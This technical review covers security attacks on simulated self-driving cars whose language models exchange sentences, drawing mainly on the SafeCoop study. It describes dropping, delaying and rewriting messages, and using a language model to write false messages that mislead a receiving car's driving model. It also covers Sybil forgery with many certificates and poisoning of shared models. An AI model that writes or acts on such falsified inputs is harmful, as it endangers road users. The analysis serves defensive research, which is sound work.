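# Attacks on cooperating self-driving cars that communicate in natural language: what access an attacker has and how driving suffers

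## How cars driven by language models share information

Cooperative driving is automated driving in which vehicles exchange information by radio and use it to choose their actions. In language-based collaborative driving, an experimental form, the vehicles exchange ordinary sentences. Each car has a multimodal language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. The model describes the road, writes a message for nearby cars, processes incoming messages and outputs a driving decision. A car can therefore learn about a cyclist whom a parked lorry hides from its own cameras. An attacker who can block, delay, rewrite or invent messages can change the information the receiving car's model uses and so make the car drive worse.

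In *SafeCoop*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks in a driving simulator. They describe their work as the first systematic study of safety and security in this kind of driving. Their cars run on LangCoop, an earlier system from an overlapping group of researchers, who had tested it without attackers.

### What vehicles exchanged before sentences

Vehicle-to-everything communication (V2X) is radio communication between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside units or networks. Its core messages consist of numbers in fixed fields, such as position and speed. *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Dewangan and Msahli, 2026) gives the Basic Safety Message and the Cooperative Awareness Message as examples. Vehicles send these messages using radio technology related to either Wi-Fi or mobile telephone networks.

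A status message of this sort describes little beyond the sender itself. For a car to benefit from its neighbours' view of the road, the cars have to share more of what their sensors pick up. The most complete option is to send raw sensor data, such as camera images or the clouds of points that a laser scanner (LiDAR) measures, but the transmission is very large. *V2V-LLM* (Chiu, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) puts the data needed to merge two cars' raw scans at about 1.9 MB per time step, compared with about 0.4 MB for merging neural features, the compressed arrays of numbers that a neural network computes partway through its work. However, only a network that fits the encoding can use these features, so cars from two manufacturers cannot simply swap them.

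Sharing detected objects takes far less data. The sender transmits a list of boxes with positions and sizes, which took at most 0.003 MB per car in the same study. The list omits anything the detector has no field for. It can record a pedestrian's position, but not that she seems about to step into the road or that the detection is doubtful.

The SafeCoop paper gives several reasons for trying natural language instead. A sentence can state both an intention and the reason for it, for instance that the sender will slow down because a cyclist is merging from the left. In principle, any model that handles the language can use the message, whichever firm built the car, and so can a human driver or a remote operator. A few sentences also contain much less data than images, raw scans or neural features. Lists of detected objects are about as small as text, so language's advantage over them has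 to come from conveying intentions and context.

### One decision cycle

Gao and colleagues write the cycle as three formulas. The ego vehicle, the car whose decisions are under discussion, has index i. Its recent observations, oᵢ, are everything its sensors delivered from k time steps ago until now. A reasoning module Rᵢ turns these observations into text.

rᵢ = Rᵢ(oᵢ)

The four parts of the text rᵢ describe, in order, the scene (such as a wet road with a junction ahead), the objects that matter and where they are, the car's target (where it has to go next), and its intention (what it plans to do in response). The car then attaches metadata sᵢ, a set of numbers that includes its position, speed and heading. The text and metadata together form the message.

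lᵢ = (rᵢ, sᵢ)

The message therefore combines sentences for the content with numbers for the sender's own state. Car i sends it and receives a message lⱼ from every other cooperating car j in range, which in SafeCoop's simulation means within 200 metres. Each sender describes positions from its own viewpoint, so a translation function Tⱼᵢ rewrites each message from car j's viewpoint into car i's. An action module Dᵢ then produces the action aᵢ.

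aᵢ = Dᵢ(oᵢ, lᵢ, {Tⱼᵢ(lⱼ) for every j ≠ i})

The car's action depends on what it has observed, its own message and the translated messages of all the others. Its own observations are always part of the formula, so a car that receives nothing can still drive on what its cameras show. But no step checks a received message against those observations before Dᵢ uses it. If a message and a camera image conflict, the language model driving the car has to choose between them, with no rule for which to prefer. In this formula, an attacker replaces lⱼ with an altered message before it reaches Dᵢ.

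### Translating "on my right"

A pedestrian on the right of one car is on the left of an oncoming car. Conventional V2X messages give positions as coordinates, which the receiver rotates and shifts into its own frame of reference. A phrase such as "on my right" contains no coordinates, so Gao and colleagues added an Agentic Transformation Function to SafeCoop. It uses language models to convert the phrase into numbers, does the geometry, and uses language models again to convert the result back into a phrase.

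The first model, a parsing agent, records each spatial statement in the message as an object, a distance, an angle and a confidence. An angle of zero is straight ahead, and angles to the right are negative. A pedestrian 4.2 m to the right and 3.31 m ahead is recorded as a pedestrian at 5.35 m and about −52 degrees, with confidence 1.0. Vague wording gets a stand-in value and a low confidence. For example, "nearby" may become 5 m with a confidence of 0.3.

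The geometry that follows is a rigid-body transformation, a rotation plus a shift, of the kind that cooperative driving systems already use. On flat ground it comes down to two lines. Let x be the distance ahead of the sender and y the distance to its left. Let the sender stand a metres ahead of the receiver and b metres to its left, with its heading turned by an angle θ to the left of the receiver's. The object's place as the receiver should have it is then:

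x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ + a

y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ + b

Finally, a recomposition agent writes the result as a sentence from the receiver's viewpoint. It keeps the structure of the original sentence and uses vague words again where confidence is low.

Suppose a sender 20 m ahead of the receiver and facing the same way reports a pedestrian 5 m ahead of itself and 3 m to its right. Then x = 5, y = −3, a = 20, b = 0 and θ = 0. Since cos θ = 1 and sin θ = 0, x′ = 5 + 20 = 25 and y′ = −3. The receiver should place the pedestrian 25 m ahead and 3 m to the right, which in polar form is about 25.2 m away at an angle of −7 degrees. Without the translation, the receiver would place her only 5 m ahead, 20 m too close, and might brake hard unnecessarily.

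If the sender faces the receiver instead, θ is 180 degrees, and the same sentence gives x′ = −5 + 20 = 15 and y′ = 3. This places the pedestrian 15 m ahead of the receiver and 3 m to its *left*.

The two answers differ only because θ differs, and the receiver has to get θ, a and b from the position and heading in the sender's metadata. False metadata can therefore misplace an object that the sentence describes correctly. The geometry is the only exact part of the procedure. If the parsing agent guesses 5 m for a "nearby" car that is really 12 m away, the error carries over into the calculated position, and the low confidence attached to the guess is the only sign that it is uncertain.

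### LangCoop

*LangCoop* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that SafeCoop's cars use. Each car takes images from a front camera, and its model answers four prompts in turn, about the scene, the objects, the navigation goal and the car's intention. The intention might be a slight adjustment to the left. The car then packages the answers with metadata such as its location, velocity and acceleration. The package stays under 2 KB.

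The researchers tested the system in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, on ten scenarios in one simulated town. Two cooperating cars drove among other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists that the simulator controlled. Both cars ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from 2024 with no training for driving, except in experiments that used another model. The driving score in the table is the share of the route a car completes, reduced for collisions and other infractions, up to a maximum of 100.

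| What the cars exchanged | Driving score, car 1 | Driving score, car 2 | Data sent (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.5 | 11.35 | 0 KB |
| Camera images | 15.3 | 31.3 | 43.1 KB |
| Text messages | 35.1 | 42.8 | 1.8 KB |
| Images and text | 33.1 | 48.8 | 44.9 KB |

Text messages used about 96% less bandwidth than images and improved the driving more. Gao and colleagues suggest that text helps more because it arrives already sorted into scene, objects and plans, while a raw image is poorly organised for another vehicle's use. With only two cars and ten scenarios, a gap of two points between rows means little, but both cars scored much higher with text than with no messages. Still, a car that scores 35 or 43 out of 100 drives badly even with honest messages and no attacker, so the damage from an attack has to be measured from that starting point.

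The form of the model's output affected the driving as much as the message did. When the model had to list future waypoints, the scores fell to 5.0 and 1.3, and the researchers settled on speed and curvature instead. Explicitly instructing the model to avoid collisions also improved the driving substantially. Since the text the model reads affects its driving this much, the text of other cars' messages plausibly does too, though the LangCoop experiments did not test this.

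In one of their illustrations, a leading car approaches a junction and sends a message that it intends to slow down. The car behind had planned to continue forward, but it slows down too, because of the message rather than any reading from its own sensors. Sharing intentions is supposed to make this kind of cooperation possible, but it works only because the following car gives weight to a stated plan, which no camera can confirm when the message arrives.

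The LangCoop tests also bear on whether cars of different makes could understand one another. When a car running GPT-4o-mini cooperated with one running Google's Gemini 2.0, the GPT-4o-mini car's score rose from 18.2 to 59.1 and the Gemini car's from 12.6 to 45.3. With a partner running Meta's Llama 3.2, the GPT-4o-mini car's score rose from 16.7 to 51.9, but the Llama car's rose only from 11.5 to 12.6, and it completed less of its route than it had alone. The paper counts both pairings as a benefit for both vehicles, which overstates the gain for the Llama car. The cars in these runs exchanged images as well as text, so the figures do not isolate what language contributes.

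### Related systems, with and without words

In *CoopReflect* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026), cars also exchange messages in English, which average under 300 bytes. Every half second of simulated time, each car's model produces a message and a simple command such as "stop" or "slow down". The model receives a written description instead of camera images. A rule-based program generates this description from the simulator's data, using only what the car's sensors could have picked up, so the results cover communication and decisions but not errors of vision.

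Without training, these cars failed to coordinate. Some messages were useless, and others made sense to a human but the receiving car's command did not fit them. In a left-turn scenario where other vehicles blocked the view, untrained cars with messaging had a collision rate of 85.6%. Debriefing the models after failed runs cut the rate to 6.7%. In each debriefing, they reviewed the run, discussed a joint strategy and wrote a summary of it to use in later runs. The models also gradually shifted to very short messages such as "hold" and "go", since long ones were hard for other models to interpret.

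Messages even reduced success at a highway exit, where untrained cars succeeded in 66.1% of runs without messages and 46.7% with them. In LangCoop, by contrast, untrained models benefited considerably from each other's text. The scenarios differ, and LangCoop gives its messages fixed fields while CoopReflect leaves the wording open, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Because honest messages may not help, an experiment on attacks needs to compare the attacked cars both with cars that receive honest messages and with cars that receive none.

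In V2V-LLM, the cars do not send each other messages. Each car sends neural features and detected objects, about 0.2 MB per time step, to one central language model. The system uses natural language only for a car's questions to the model, such as whether anything is hidden behind the vehicle in front, and for the model's answers. Chiu and colleagues evaluated it on recordings from real roads, which researchers had made by driving two LiDAR-equipped vehicles near each other. On one of the two sets of recordings, the model's suggested trajectories would have led to a collision in 3.0% of cases, against 4.6% with a single car's data. The recorded cars could not react to the suggestions, so this is evidence about the quality of the plans and does not show how a car would fare if it followed them. An attacker who falsified a car's contribution would have to alter features or detections, so results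 on V2V-LLM do not carry over to systems where cars exchange sentences without further argument.

*MDrive* (Coscoy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, a common set of tests, for cooperative driving systems. Its 225 scenarios are drawn from official categories of pre-crash situations and from real V2X data, and they run in a simulation where each car's actions affect what it meets next. Cooperating systems generally did better than single cars, but sharing perception did not always lead to better plans. Negotiation between cars helped overall but did harm in complex, dense traffic. This finding is about negotiation between driving systems in general, so it supports the caution that CoopReflect suggests but is not direct evidence about messages in natural language.

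### How far this is from the road

As of late 2026, the published evidence on language-based collaborative driving comes mainly from simulation. LangCoop, SafeCoop and CoopReflect all ran in the CARLA simulator, and V2V-LLM used recordings. In *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 400 publications on cooperating automated vehicles, covering work up to the end of May 2026. They found that evaluation was still done mostly in simulation, on curated benchmarks and in offline tests, and concluded that coordination by large general-purpose models lacks verifiable real-time safety guarantees in open traffic.

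Speed is a large part of the difficulty. In SafeCoop, the simulator waits for every model to produce its output before advancing, so a slow model doesn't delay the car's response. On a road, traffic would keep moving in the meantime. CoopReflect's original cars needed about 10 seconds of real time for each half-second step. Cui and colleagues then trained a much smaller model to imitate the successful runs. It decided in 0.14 to 0.45 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, although they had not fully accounted for delays or for cars that act out of step. SafeCoop puts strict real-time requirements at 0.02 to 0.5 seconds. *CoLMDriver* (Liu, 2025) names unstable delays and weak spatial planning as the obstacles to using language models in cooperative driving. Its system, also simulated, negotiates in language while a separate component generates the car's waypoints.

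Language models are closer to practical use in the less urgent parts of V2X. Dewangan and Msahli (August 2026) report that research and pilot deployments are exploring them for summarising messages and supporting human operators, but that they are not yet part of safety-critical control loops. Free text already travels alongside the numerical messages, in hazard notifications, roadside advisories, maintenance notices and companion phone applications.

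## How attackers are classed by the access they have

Gao and colleagues define an attack as a deliberate change to a shared message that misleads another car's decisions, and they write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. As in the decision cycle above, car i is the ego vehicle and car j is the sender, although the SafeCoop paper swaps the two letters when it states this problem.

Choose Φ to minimise M(aᵢ), where

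aᵢ = Dᵢ(oᵢ, lᵢ, Tⱼᵢ(l̂ⱼ), {Tₖᵢ(lₖ) for every k other than i and j})

l̂ⱼ = Φ(lⱼ)

Φ is whatever the attacker does to the message, turning the sender's original lⱼ into the version that arrives, l̂ⱼ. As before, the action module Dᵢ chooses the action aᵢ from the car's observations oᵢ, its own message lᵢ and the translated messages of the others. The attacker looks for the Φ that minimizes M, a measure of how well the car drives, such as a safety score or the rate at which it avoids collisions.

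The attack changes only one input to Dᵢ. The car's cameras still work and the other cars' messages arrive intact, so the attacker has to mislead the car despite this other information. The formula does not specify where Φ acts. The sending car may transmit a false message, or someone may interfere with an honest car's message in transit. The victim's model receives the same words in both cases, but cryptographic protection works against interference in transit and does almost nothing against a dishonest sender.

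SafeCoop's attacks drop messages at random, draw old ones from a store, have a language model rewrite text and add random noise to numbers. Gao and colleagues describe no search for the change that lowers the score most, so these attacks do not solve the optimisation problem above. The results therefore measure the effects of these procedures, and an attacker with the same access who tuned Φ against the victim's model could do at least as much damage.

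### Four levels of access

The SafeCoop paper sorts attacks into four levels of access to the message system. In connection disruption, the attacker blocks some or all messages. In relay and replay attacks, the attacker changes the timing of messages but not their content. A relay attack replaces the current message with an old one, while a replay attack delivers both. In content spoofing, the attacker changes or invents what a message says. In multi-connection forgery, also known as a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as several vehicles.

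The levels of access differ in which security property fails. Availability means that messages get through, and freshness means that they describe current conditions. A message has integrity if it arrives as its sender wrote it, and authenticity if it comes from the vehicle it names as its sender. The table follows from SafeCoop's definitions, except for the credentials column, which assumes that the network signs its messages. SafeCoop's attack model doesn't include signing.

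| Attack | Read messages? | Alter or write messages? | Control timing? | Hold credentials, if messages are signed? | Property that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection disruption | No | No | No, only block delivery | No | Availability |
| Relay | Only record them | No | Yes, and withhold the current message | No | Freshness |
| Replay | Only record them | No | Yes, but the current message still arrives | No | Freshness |
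| Content spoofing in another car's message | Yes | Yes | Has to intercept the original | Yes, the sender's | Integrity |
| Content spoofing in the attacker's own message | No | Yes | No | Yes, its own | None of the four: the message is genuine but false |
| Multi-connection forgery | No | Yes | No | Yes, several at once | Authenticity |

Content spoofing has two rows because SafeCoop's definition, l̂ⱼ ≠ lⱼ, covers two attackers with very different access. One intercepts and rewrites messages between other cars, while the other sends false messages of its own.

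The formula fits some levels better than others. Content spoofing fits it exactly, because it is a function that takes one message and returns another. A relay attack also needs a store of earlier messages, and a replay attack returns two messages for one. Forgery adds m invented vehicles to the N real ones, so it changes the set of messages that the ego vehicle receives and need not alter any individual message.

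### Message signing and certificates

Conventional V2X networks rely on digital signatures to keep out false messages. A vehicle has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it gives out. From the private key and a message it computes a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the two belong together. If someone alters a single character of the message, the check fails. Raya and Hubaux (2007), in *Securing vehicular ad hoc networks*, write a vehicle's broadcast as:

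V → everyone: M, Sig[M | T], Cert

V is the vehicle, M is the message and T is a time stamp. Sig[M | T] is the signature over the message and time stamp joined together. Cert is a certificate, which consists of V's public key and a signature over that key by a certification authority that every vehicle trusts. The receiver uses its stored copy of the authority's public key to check the certificate. It then checks the message with the public key in the certificate and compares the time stamp with its own clock. An attacker cannot put a new time on an old message because the signature covers T.

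Messages stay unencrypted because they contain nothing secret and every nearby car needs to read them. Anyone with a suitable receiver can read them too, so read access does little to distinguish attackers. Raya and Hubaux calculate that a signature and certificate add about 140 bytes, which can be more than a numerical status message contains. The text messages in the LangCoop tests averaged 1.8 KB, so 140 bytes would lengthen them by only about 8%.

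In North America, the IEEE 1609.2 standard covers signed messages and certificates, and the Security Credential Management System (SCMS) issues the certificates. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes the system's design, which an industry consortium developed with the US Department of Transportation. At full size it would issue about 300 billion certificates a year to 300 million vehicles. Each vehicle needs many certificates for privacy, because a vehicle that always used the same one would be easy to follow. It therefore receives a supply of pseudonym certificates, which contain no real-world identity, and switches between them, for example every five minutes. The design also splits the work among separate organisations, so that at least two of them would have to collude to track a car. If a vehicle misbehaves,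 other vehicles can report it, and the system can then put it on a revocation list. Receivers reject messages from any device on the list.

Europe has a counterpart, with technical specifications from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) and an EU-wide credential system. According to *EU CCMS Security Policy*, a summary from ISO/TC 204, the international standards committee for intelligent transport, the credential system manages enrolment credentials and authorisation tickets and requires short-lived pseudonym certificates for routine messages. Several root authorities can take part. Under the Joint Research Centre's *CPOC Protocol Release1*, a central contact point collects their certificates and passes them to a manager, who compiles the European list of trusted authorities. ETSI's test document, *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Testing; Interoperability test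 specifications for security*, includes cases where a certificate is used in the wrong region, has an invalid validity period or comes from a revoked issuer. These tests check the sender's credentials, not whether its message is true.

### What signing stops

Signing does not protect against jamming, because a receiver can only check a message that arrives. Raya and Hubaux conclude that once messages carry signatures, jamming is the only way an outsider can still disrupt the service. They propose switching to another channel or radio technology. If every link fails, the car should turn off its cooperative features and tell the driver. Signing can also make a partial loss worse. In one version of SafeCoop's connection disruption, only some components of a message go missing. If the sender had signed the whole message as one unit, the remaining components would fail the check and the receiver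 would lose them too.

A receiver that checks time stamps rejects only messages older than its permitted age. If it accepts messages up to one second old, an attacker could deliver a correctly signed position that is about 14 metres out of date for a car travelling at 50 km/h. Medam (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*, a proposal for defending conventional V2X networks, lists replays inside the permitted period as a remaining risk. IEEE 1609.2 provides a service that detects exact duplicates, which helps against replay, where the receiver gets the same message twice. It would not help against a relay attacker who holds back the original message and delivers it once, because the receiver has no earlier copy to compare.

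Raya and Hubaux also describe a wormhole attack, in which the attacker records messages in one place and sends them over a fast link to another. The messages are correctly signed and can be recent enough to pass the time check, but they describe the wrong stretch of road. SafeCoop's levels don't clearly cover this attack, because it leaves the content unchanged and may add only negligible delay. A receiver could still notice that the sender's stated position is implausibly far away.

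Signatures work well against an outsider who edits messages, because an edited message fails the check and the receiver discards it. If the attacker also intercepted the original, the receiver gets nothing usable, so attempted content spoofing becomes connection disruption.

An insider is an attacker who holds valid credentials, so its false messages pass all these checks. Raya and Hubaux state that a valid signature guarantees only that the message comes from a vehicle that was trusted when it received its keys. An attacker can become an insider by misusing its own car, taking over someone else's, or stealing credentials. Secure hardware makes keys harder to steal, but a device that signs whatever the car's computer passes to it will sign a false sentence too. For their language model guardrail, Dewangan and Msahli assume that signatures cannot be forged but still count credentialed insiders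 among the attackers. SafeCoop's results on content spoofing therefore describe what an insider could do in a signed network.

An outsider can sometimes get an uncompromised car to sign false information. Medam's example is GPS spoofing, in which the attacker transmits counterfeit satellite signals and the victim's receiver computes a wrong position. The car then signs and broadcasts that position. In language-based collaborative driving, the wrong position could also make the receiving car misinterpret the sender's sentences, since it uses the sender's position to work out where "on my right" is.

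SCMS deals with lying insiders by detecting them and revoking their certificates. Brecht and colleagues made revocation efficient by letting one compact entry on the revocation list cover a device's many certificates. But they leave the detection methods to other work, and most vehicles cannot connect to the system often. Medam points out that an attacker can keep switching to new certificates until news of a revocation spreads. An insider can therefore keep lying until someone detects the lies and the updated list reaches other cars.

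The threat assessment behind SCMS also assumed that applications would use the messages to warn a human driver and could not control the car based on a radio message alone. On that assumption, it concluded that hacking SCMS posed no direct risk to life and that the main risk was drivers switching the system off after too many false warnings. This conclusion does not carry over to language-based collaborative driving, where a car passes the text it receives to the model that chooses its actions.

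### How many identities one car can have

Certificates prevent an outsider from faking vehicles, because each fake vehicle would need its own certificate. An insider already has several, and the system's designers must choose how many are valid at once.

Brecht and colleagues describe an earlier American trial in which each certificate was valid for one particular five-minute period. A car needed 105,120 certificates to cover a year and more than 300,000 to cover three, and over 95% would go unused because people drive for only a small part of the day. The designers therefore preferred certificates that last a week, with at least 20 valid at the same time. At 20 a week, a car needs 1,040 a year, about a hundredth of the number in the trial. The designers acknowledge that this lets someone who compromises a single device pose as many vehicles at once. Twenty is also the largest number of false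 vehicles that Gao and colleagues test in SafeCoop.

European designs vary more widely. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) reports pools of 10 to 100 certificates in the schemes that ETSI reviewed, with 100 recommended by the European Commission. One exception, Issue First Activate Later, allows a vehicle only one at a time. *Secure Vehicular Communication Systems* (2009) describes another design in which each vehicle has exactly one active key pair per period. *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016) warns that an attacking vehicle can amplify its misbehaviour if it has several credentials that are valid at the same time, and identifies a fixed policy on how long each pseudonym lasts as a countermeasure.

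A pool of pseudonyms protects privacy because neighbouring cars cannot tell that the certificates belong to one vehicle. For the same reason, they cannot recognise a Sybil attack from its certificates. If each car has only one valid certificate at a time, it can still change its pseudonym but cannot appear as two vehicles at once. Designers must then either supply a huge number of short-lived certificates or have cars change pseudonyms less often, which makes the cars easier to track.

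### Whether the levels form a ladder

Gao and colleagues present their levels as progressively more complex, from simple disruption to forgery. Attackers at some levels also have the powers of the levels below. A relay attacker must be able to block messages because it has to withhold the current one. An attacker who rewrites another car's message in transit has to intercept the original, which takes similar control over the channel.

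An insider, meaning a car with valid credentials, can lie in its own messages even if it cannot block or delay anyone else's. The same is true of a car that uses 20 certificates to pose as 20 vehicles. A jammer needs no certificate to cut a group of cars off from one another.

The levels make more sense as two separate kinds of access. An attacker that controls the channel can block or delay messages and, if they are unsigned, rewrite them. An attacker that is a member of the network can lie under its own name and, if it has several valid certificates, under several names. Signing prevents rewriting, the most powerful use of the channel, but does not stop members from lying. An attacker may have both kinds of access. *Evaluating Vulnerabilities of Connected Vehicles Under Cyber Attacks by Attack-Defense Tree* (Mollah, Wang and Fang, 2025) gives the example of a compromised roadside unit,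 which could distribute false traffic alerts and also suppress genuine safety broadcasts.

An attacker can sometimes block messages by lying instead of jamming. In the hidden vehicle attack that Raya and Hubaux describe, a car stops broadcasting a warning as soon as it learns that a neighbour is better placed to spread it. An attacker can therefore silence the warning by falsely claiming the better position. Whether an insider can block messages thus depends partly on the rules the cars follow when they communicate. The attack concerns a protocol for structured messages, but cars that negotiate in words could have a similar weakness if one car's offer to pass on a warning led another to stay quiet.

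Forgery fits the four levels worst, because in SafeCoop it serves mainly to amplify the other attacks. The false vehicles repeat an old message or confirm an invented obstacle, so that one attacker's claim seems to come from several independent vehicles. The order of the levels is a reasonable guide to how much an attacker has to build, since adding noise to a radio channel takes less preparation than creating a group of consistent false vehicles. But it does not establish how much access the attacker needs, and still less how much harm follows.

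### Other ways of sorting attackers

Three schemes for conventional V2X networks classify attackers by identity or position, while SafeCoop classifies them by what happens to the message. The table places the same five attackers in each scheme.

| Attacker | SafeCoop | Raya and Hubaux | Mollah and colleagues | Medam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jammer without a certificate | Connection disruption | Outsider, active | External, active | External radio adversary |
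| Certified car that lies | Content spoofing | Insider, active | Internal, active | Insider |
| Eavesdropper | No level | Passive | Passive | No profile |
| Hostile program inside the victim's car | No level | Outside its scope | Internal, active | No profile |
| Sender of corrupted updates to a shared model | No level | No class | A listed threat without its own class | Federated poisoner |

Raya and Hubaux classify attackers by membership (insider or outsider), motivation (malicious or rational), method (active or passive) and scope (local or extended). They combine these into a short code such as I₂.R.A.L, which denotes an attacker who controls two members of the network, seeks personal gain, sends signals and operates in a limited area.

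SafeCoop's levels do not cover motivation, but its formula assumes an attacker who minimises the victim's driving performance. Such an attacker is malicious in Raya and Hubaux's sense, because it aims to do harm and seeks no benefit for itself. Their example of a rational attacker spreads false traffic information so that other drivers leave the road and its own way is clear. That attacker would minimise its own travel time. The victim might take the detour safely and complete its route, and a measure such as collision avoidance would then show no harm.

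Passive attackers mainly threaten privacy. A listener changes no message, so it has no effect on driving in the formula, but it can use the broadcasts to track people. Scope matters for attacks that cannot be detected from a single message. In what Raya and Hubaux call the bush telegraph attack, vehicles under the attacker's control pass a report along and each adds an error. Each error is small enough for neighbouring vehicles to accept, but together they can make the final report badly wrong.

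Mollah and colleagues combine two distinctions, external against internal and passive against active, with the Dolev-Yao attacker, a standard model from cryptography. This attacker fully controls the communication channel and can listen, replay, alter, inject and impersonate. The model is a useful worst case for designers, but it does not distinguish the levels of access that SafeCoop separates. Under this model, a jammer who cannot read messages and an interceptor who rewrites them are both weaker versions of the same attacker.

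Their scheme shows attack routes that bypass V2X messages. An internal attacker who reaches the network connecting a car's own electronic components could inject false braking or steering commands without having to mislead a language model. The scheme also shows that attackers can change class. An outsider who takes over a roadside unit then acts much like an insider.

The attack-defence tree in their title puts the attacker's goal at the root and the necessary steps at the leaves, with countermeasures attached to each step. Each leaf has a vulnerability index between 0 and 1. In the usual case, the index is the larger of α(1 − n/5) and αβ, where n is the number of defences at that step, α is a weight that falls as countermeasures are added, and β is a weight that falls as intrusion detection improves. For a step whose only defence is a basic intrusion detector, α = 0.5, n = 1 and β = 0.67,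 so the two values are 0.40 and about 0.34, and the index is 0.40. The index helps to find steps with few defences. The researchers assigned the weights and did not base them on attempted attacks, so the index does not measure how often an attack would succeed or how much it would affect driving.

Medam's three profiles classify attackers by their relation to the credential system. One is the insider, who has a valid certificate. Another is the external radio adversary, who has none but is close enough to jam signals, replay messages or spoof GPS. This classification shows the limits of signing clearly, but it groups blocking with delay, and the two need different defences.

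The third profile, the federated poisoner, attacks the training of a shared model. In federated learning, each car trains a copy of a model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which merges them into a new version for the whole fleet. A poisoner submits corrupted changes so that the fleet's detection model learns to overlook attacks. The harm begins before anyone sends a false driving message, and it can reach cars that never come within radio range of the attacker. Medam proposes an architecture to defend against all three profiles but reports no experiments. SafeCoop's cars do not train together, so this attack is not possible in its simulation. The cars in CoopReflect develop joint strategies in debriefings after failed runs, and a dishonest participant could plausibly introduce a bad rule there that affects later journeys.

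## How harm to driving is measured

A false message does damage only if it changes how a car moves, so measuring the harm requires letting the car drive on and observing what happens. The receiving car's model may choose the same action it would have chosen without the message. It may also react harmlessly, such as by slowing a little on an empty road, or brake so hard that the car behind hits it. Counting altered messages, or checking whether the model treated them as true, cannot distinguish these cases.

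In closed-loop evaluation, the car's actions change what it meets next. If a false warning makes it stop in the middle of a junction, the simulated traffic has to react to the stationary car, and the car has to get out of the junction. Tests on recorded journeys, like those of V2V-LLM, cannot show these effects. *Towards Collaborative Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives this interaction as one reason for closed-loop simulation, and the expense and danger of crashes on real roads as the other.

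Their results show that an offline measure can reveal little about driving. They compared a system that receives neural features from a roadside unit with the same system driving alone. Sharing reduced the average error in the predicted path by less than 3%, from 0.636 to 0.619, but raised the driving score from 33.81 to 77.15. Better detection did not reliably mean better driving either. One method of sharing features led to more accurate detection than exchanging lists of detected objects (0.64 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), but a lower driving score (44.00 against 52.40). None of these systems exchanges sentences, but a car that reads messages has more steps between its input and its steering.

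### SafeCoop's test bed

SafeCoop tests four LangCoop cars in 32 critical scenarios in the CARLA simulator. The cars can exchange messages within 200 metres of each other. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, drives the cars and rewrites messages for the attacker.

Critical scenarios are situations in which a crash is likely unless the car reacts well. In the simulation platform that Liu and colleagues built on CARLA, for example, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle, a cyclist appears from behind a building, or a car has to turn across oncoming traffic. Messages are especially valuable here because another car may see what the ego vehicle cannot. On an ordinary stretch of road, both the benefit of honest messages and the harm from false ones would probably be smaller.

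The results also depend on the driving model. In the LangCoop tests, Gao and colleagues ran the same system on six models. The two cars scored 11.6 and 19.0 with Llama 3.2, and 32.0 and 72.1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A different model might be harder or easier to deceive, so SafeCoop's figures, which come from cars running GPT-4.1-mini, may not apply to cars running other models.

The text of the SafeCoop paper leaves unclear how many of the four cars the attacker targeted, what share of messages the attacker dropped, how old the delayed messages were and how many times the researchers ran each scenario. Without the first three details, readers can't tell whether an attack did little damage because that type of attack is weak or because the researchers applied little of it. It is also hard to judge how much of a difference between two scores is due to chance without knowing the number of runs.

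### The driving score

The main measure is the driving score (DS), which is route completion (RC) multiplied by an infraction score (IS). RC is the share of the route that the car covers.

DS = RC × IS

IS = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_N

Each car starts with an infraction score of 1, and each of the N infractions on the route multiplies that score by a factor r.

| Infraction | Factor r |
|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 |
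| Collision with another vehicle | 0.60 |
| Collision with a fixed object | 0.65 |
| Timeout (the car takes too long) | 0.70 |
| Failure to maintain a minimum speed | 0.70 |
| Failure to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 |

Suppose a car covers 80% of its route, hits one other vehicle and runs out of time. Its score is 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.336, or 33.6 on the results' 0-to-100 scale. A second collision with a vehicle would reduce the score to 20.2. The overall driving score is the average over all routes and cars.

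The three collision factors come from earlier work with CARLA. *TransFuser* (2022), a paper on a system that combines camera and LiDAR data, uses the same values and adds a factor of 0.70 for running a red light. SafeCoop's published list has no red-light factor. If the list is complete, a car that runs a red light because of a false message loses no points unless it hits something or breaks another rule. The LangCoop experiments did penalise traffic-light violations and leaving the lane, which is another reason not to compare scores across the two papers.

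### Driving with and without honest messages

SafeCoop has two baselines without an attacker. In one the cars exchange honest messages, and in the other they exchange none.

| Measure | Honest messages | No messages |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 55.94 | 34.72 |
| Route completion | 72.07% | 55.71% |
| Collisions with pedestrians per km | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Collisions with vehicles per km | 0.51 | 1.04 |
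| Collisions with fixed objects per km | 0.15 | 0.75 |

Messages raise the driving score by 21.22 points. Dividing the driving score by route completion gives the average infraction score, weighted towards the routes on which the cars got further. This average is about 0.78 with messages and 0.62 without. Roughly half of the improvement in driving score comes from the cars getting further, and the rest from their committing fewer or less serious infractions.

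As in the LangCoop tests, even the cooperating cars drive badly. The three rates add up to about one collision per kilometre, compared with 2.4 for cars without messages. But a perfect score is not a realistic standard in such scenarios. On the routes Liu and colleagues used, a hand-written driving program with access to the simulator's internal data scored only 82.58.

If an attack only made messages useless, and the cars ignored them, the score should fall to about 34.72, which is what the cars score without messages. A score clearly below that suggests that the cars would have driven better without communicating.

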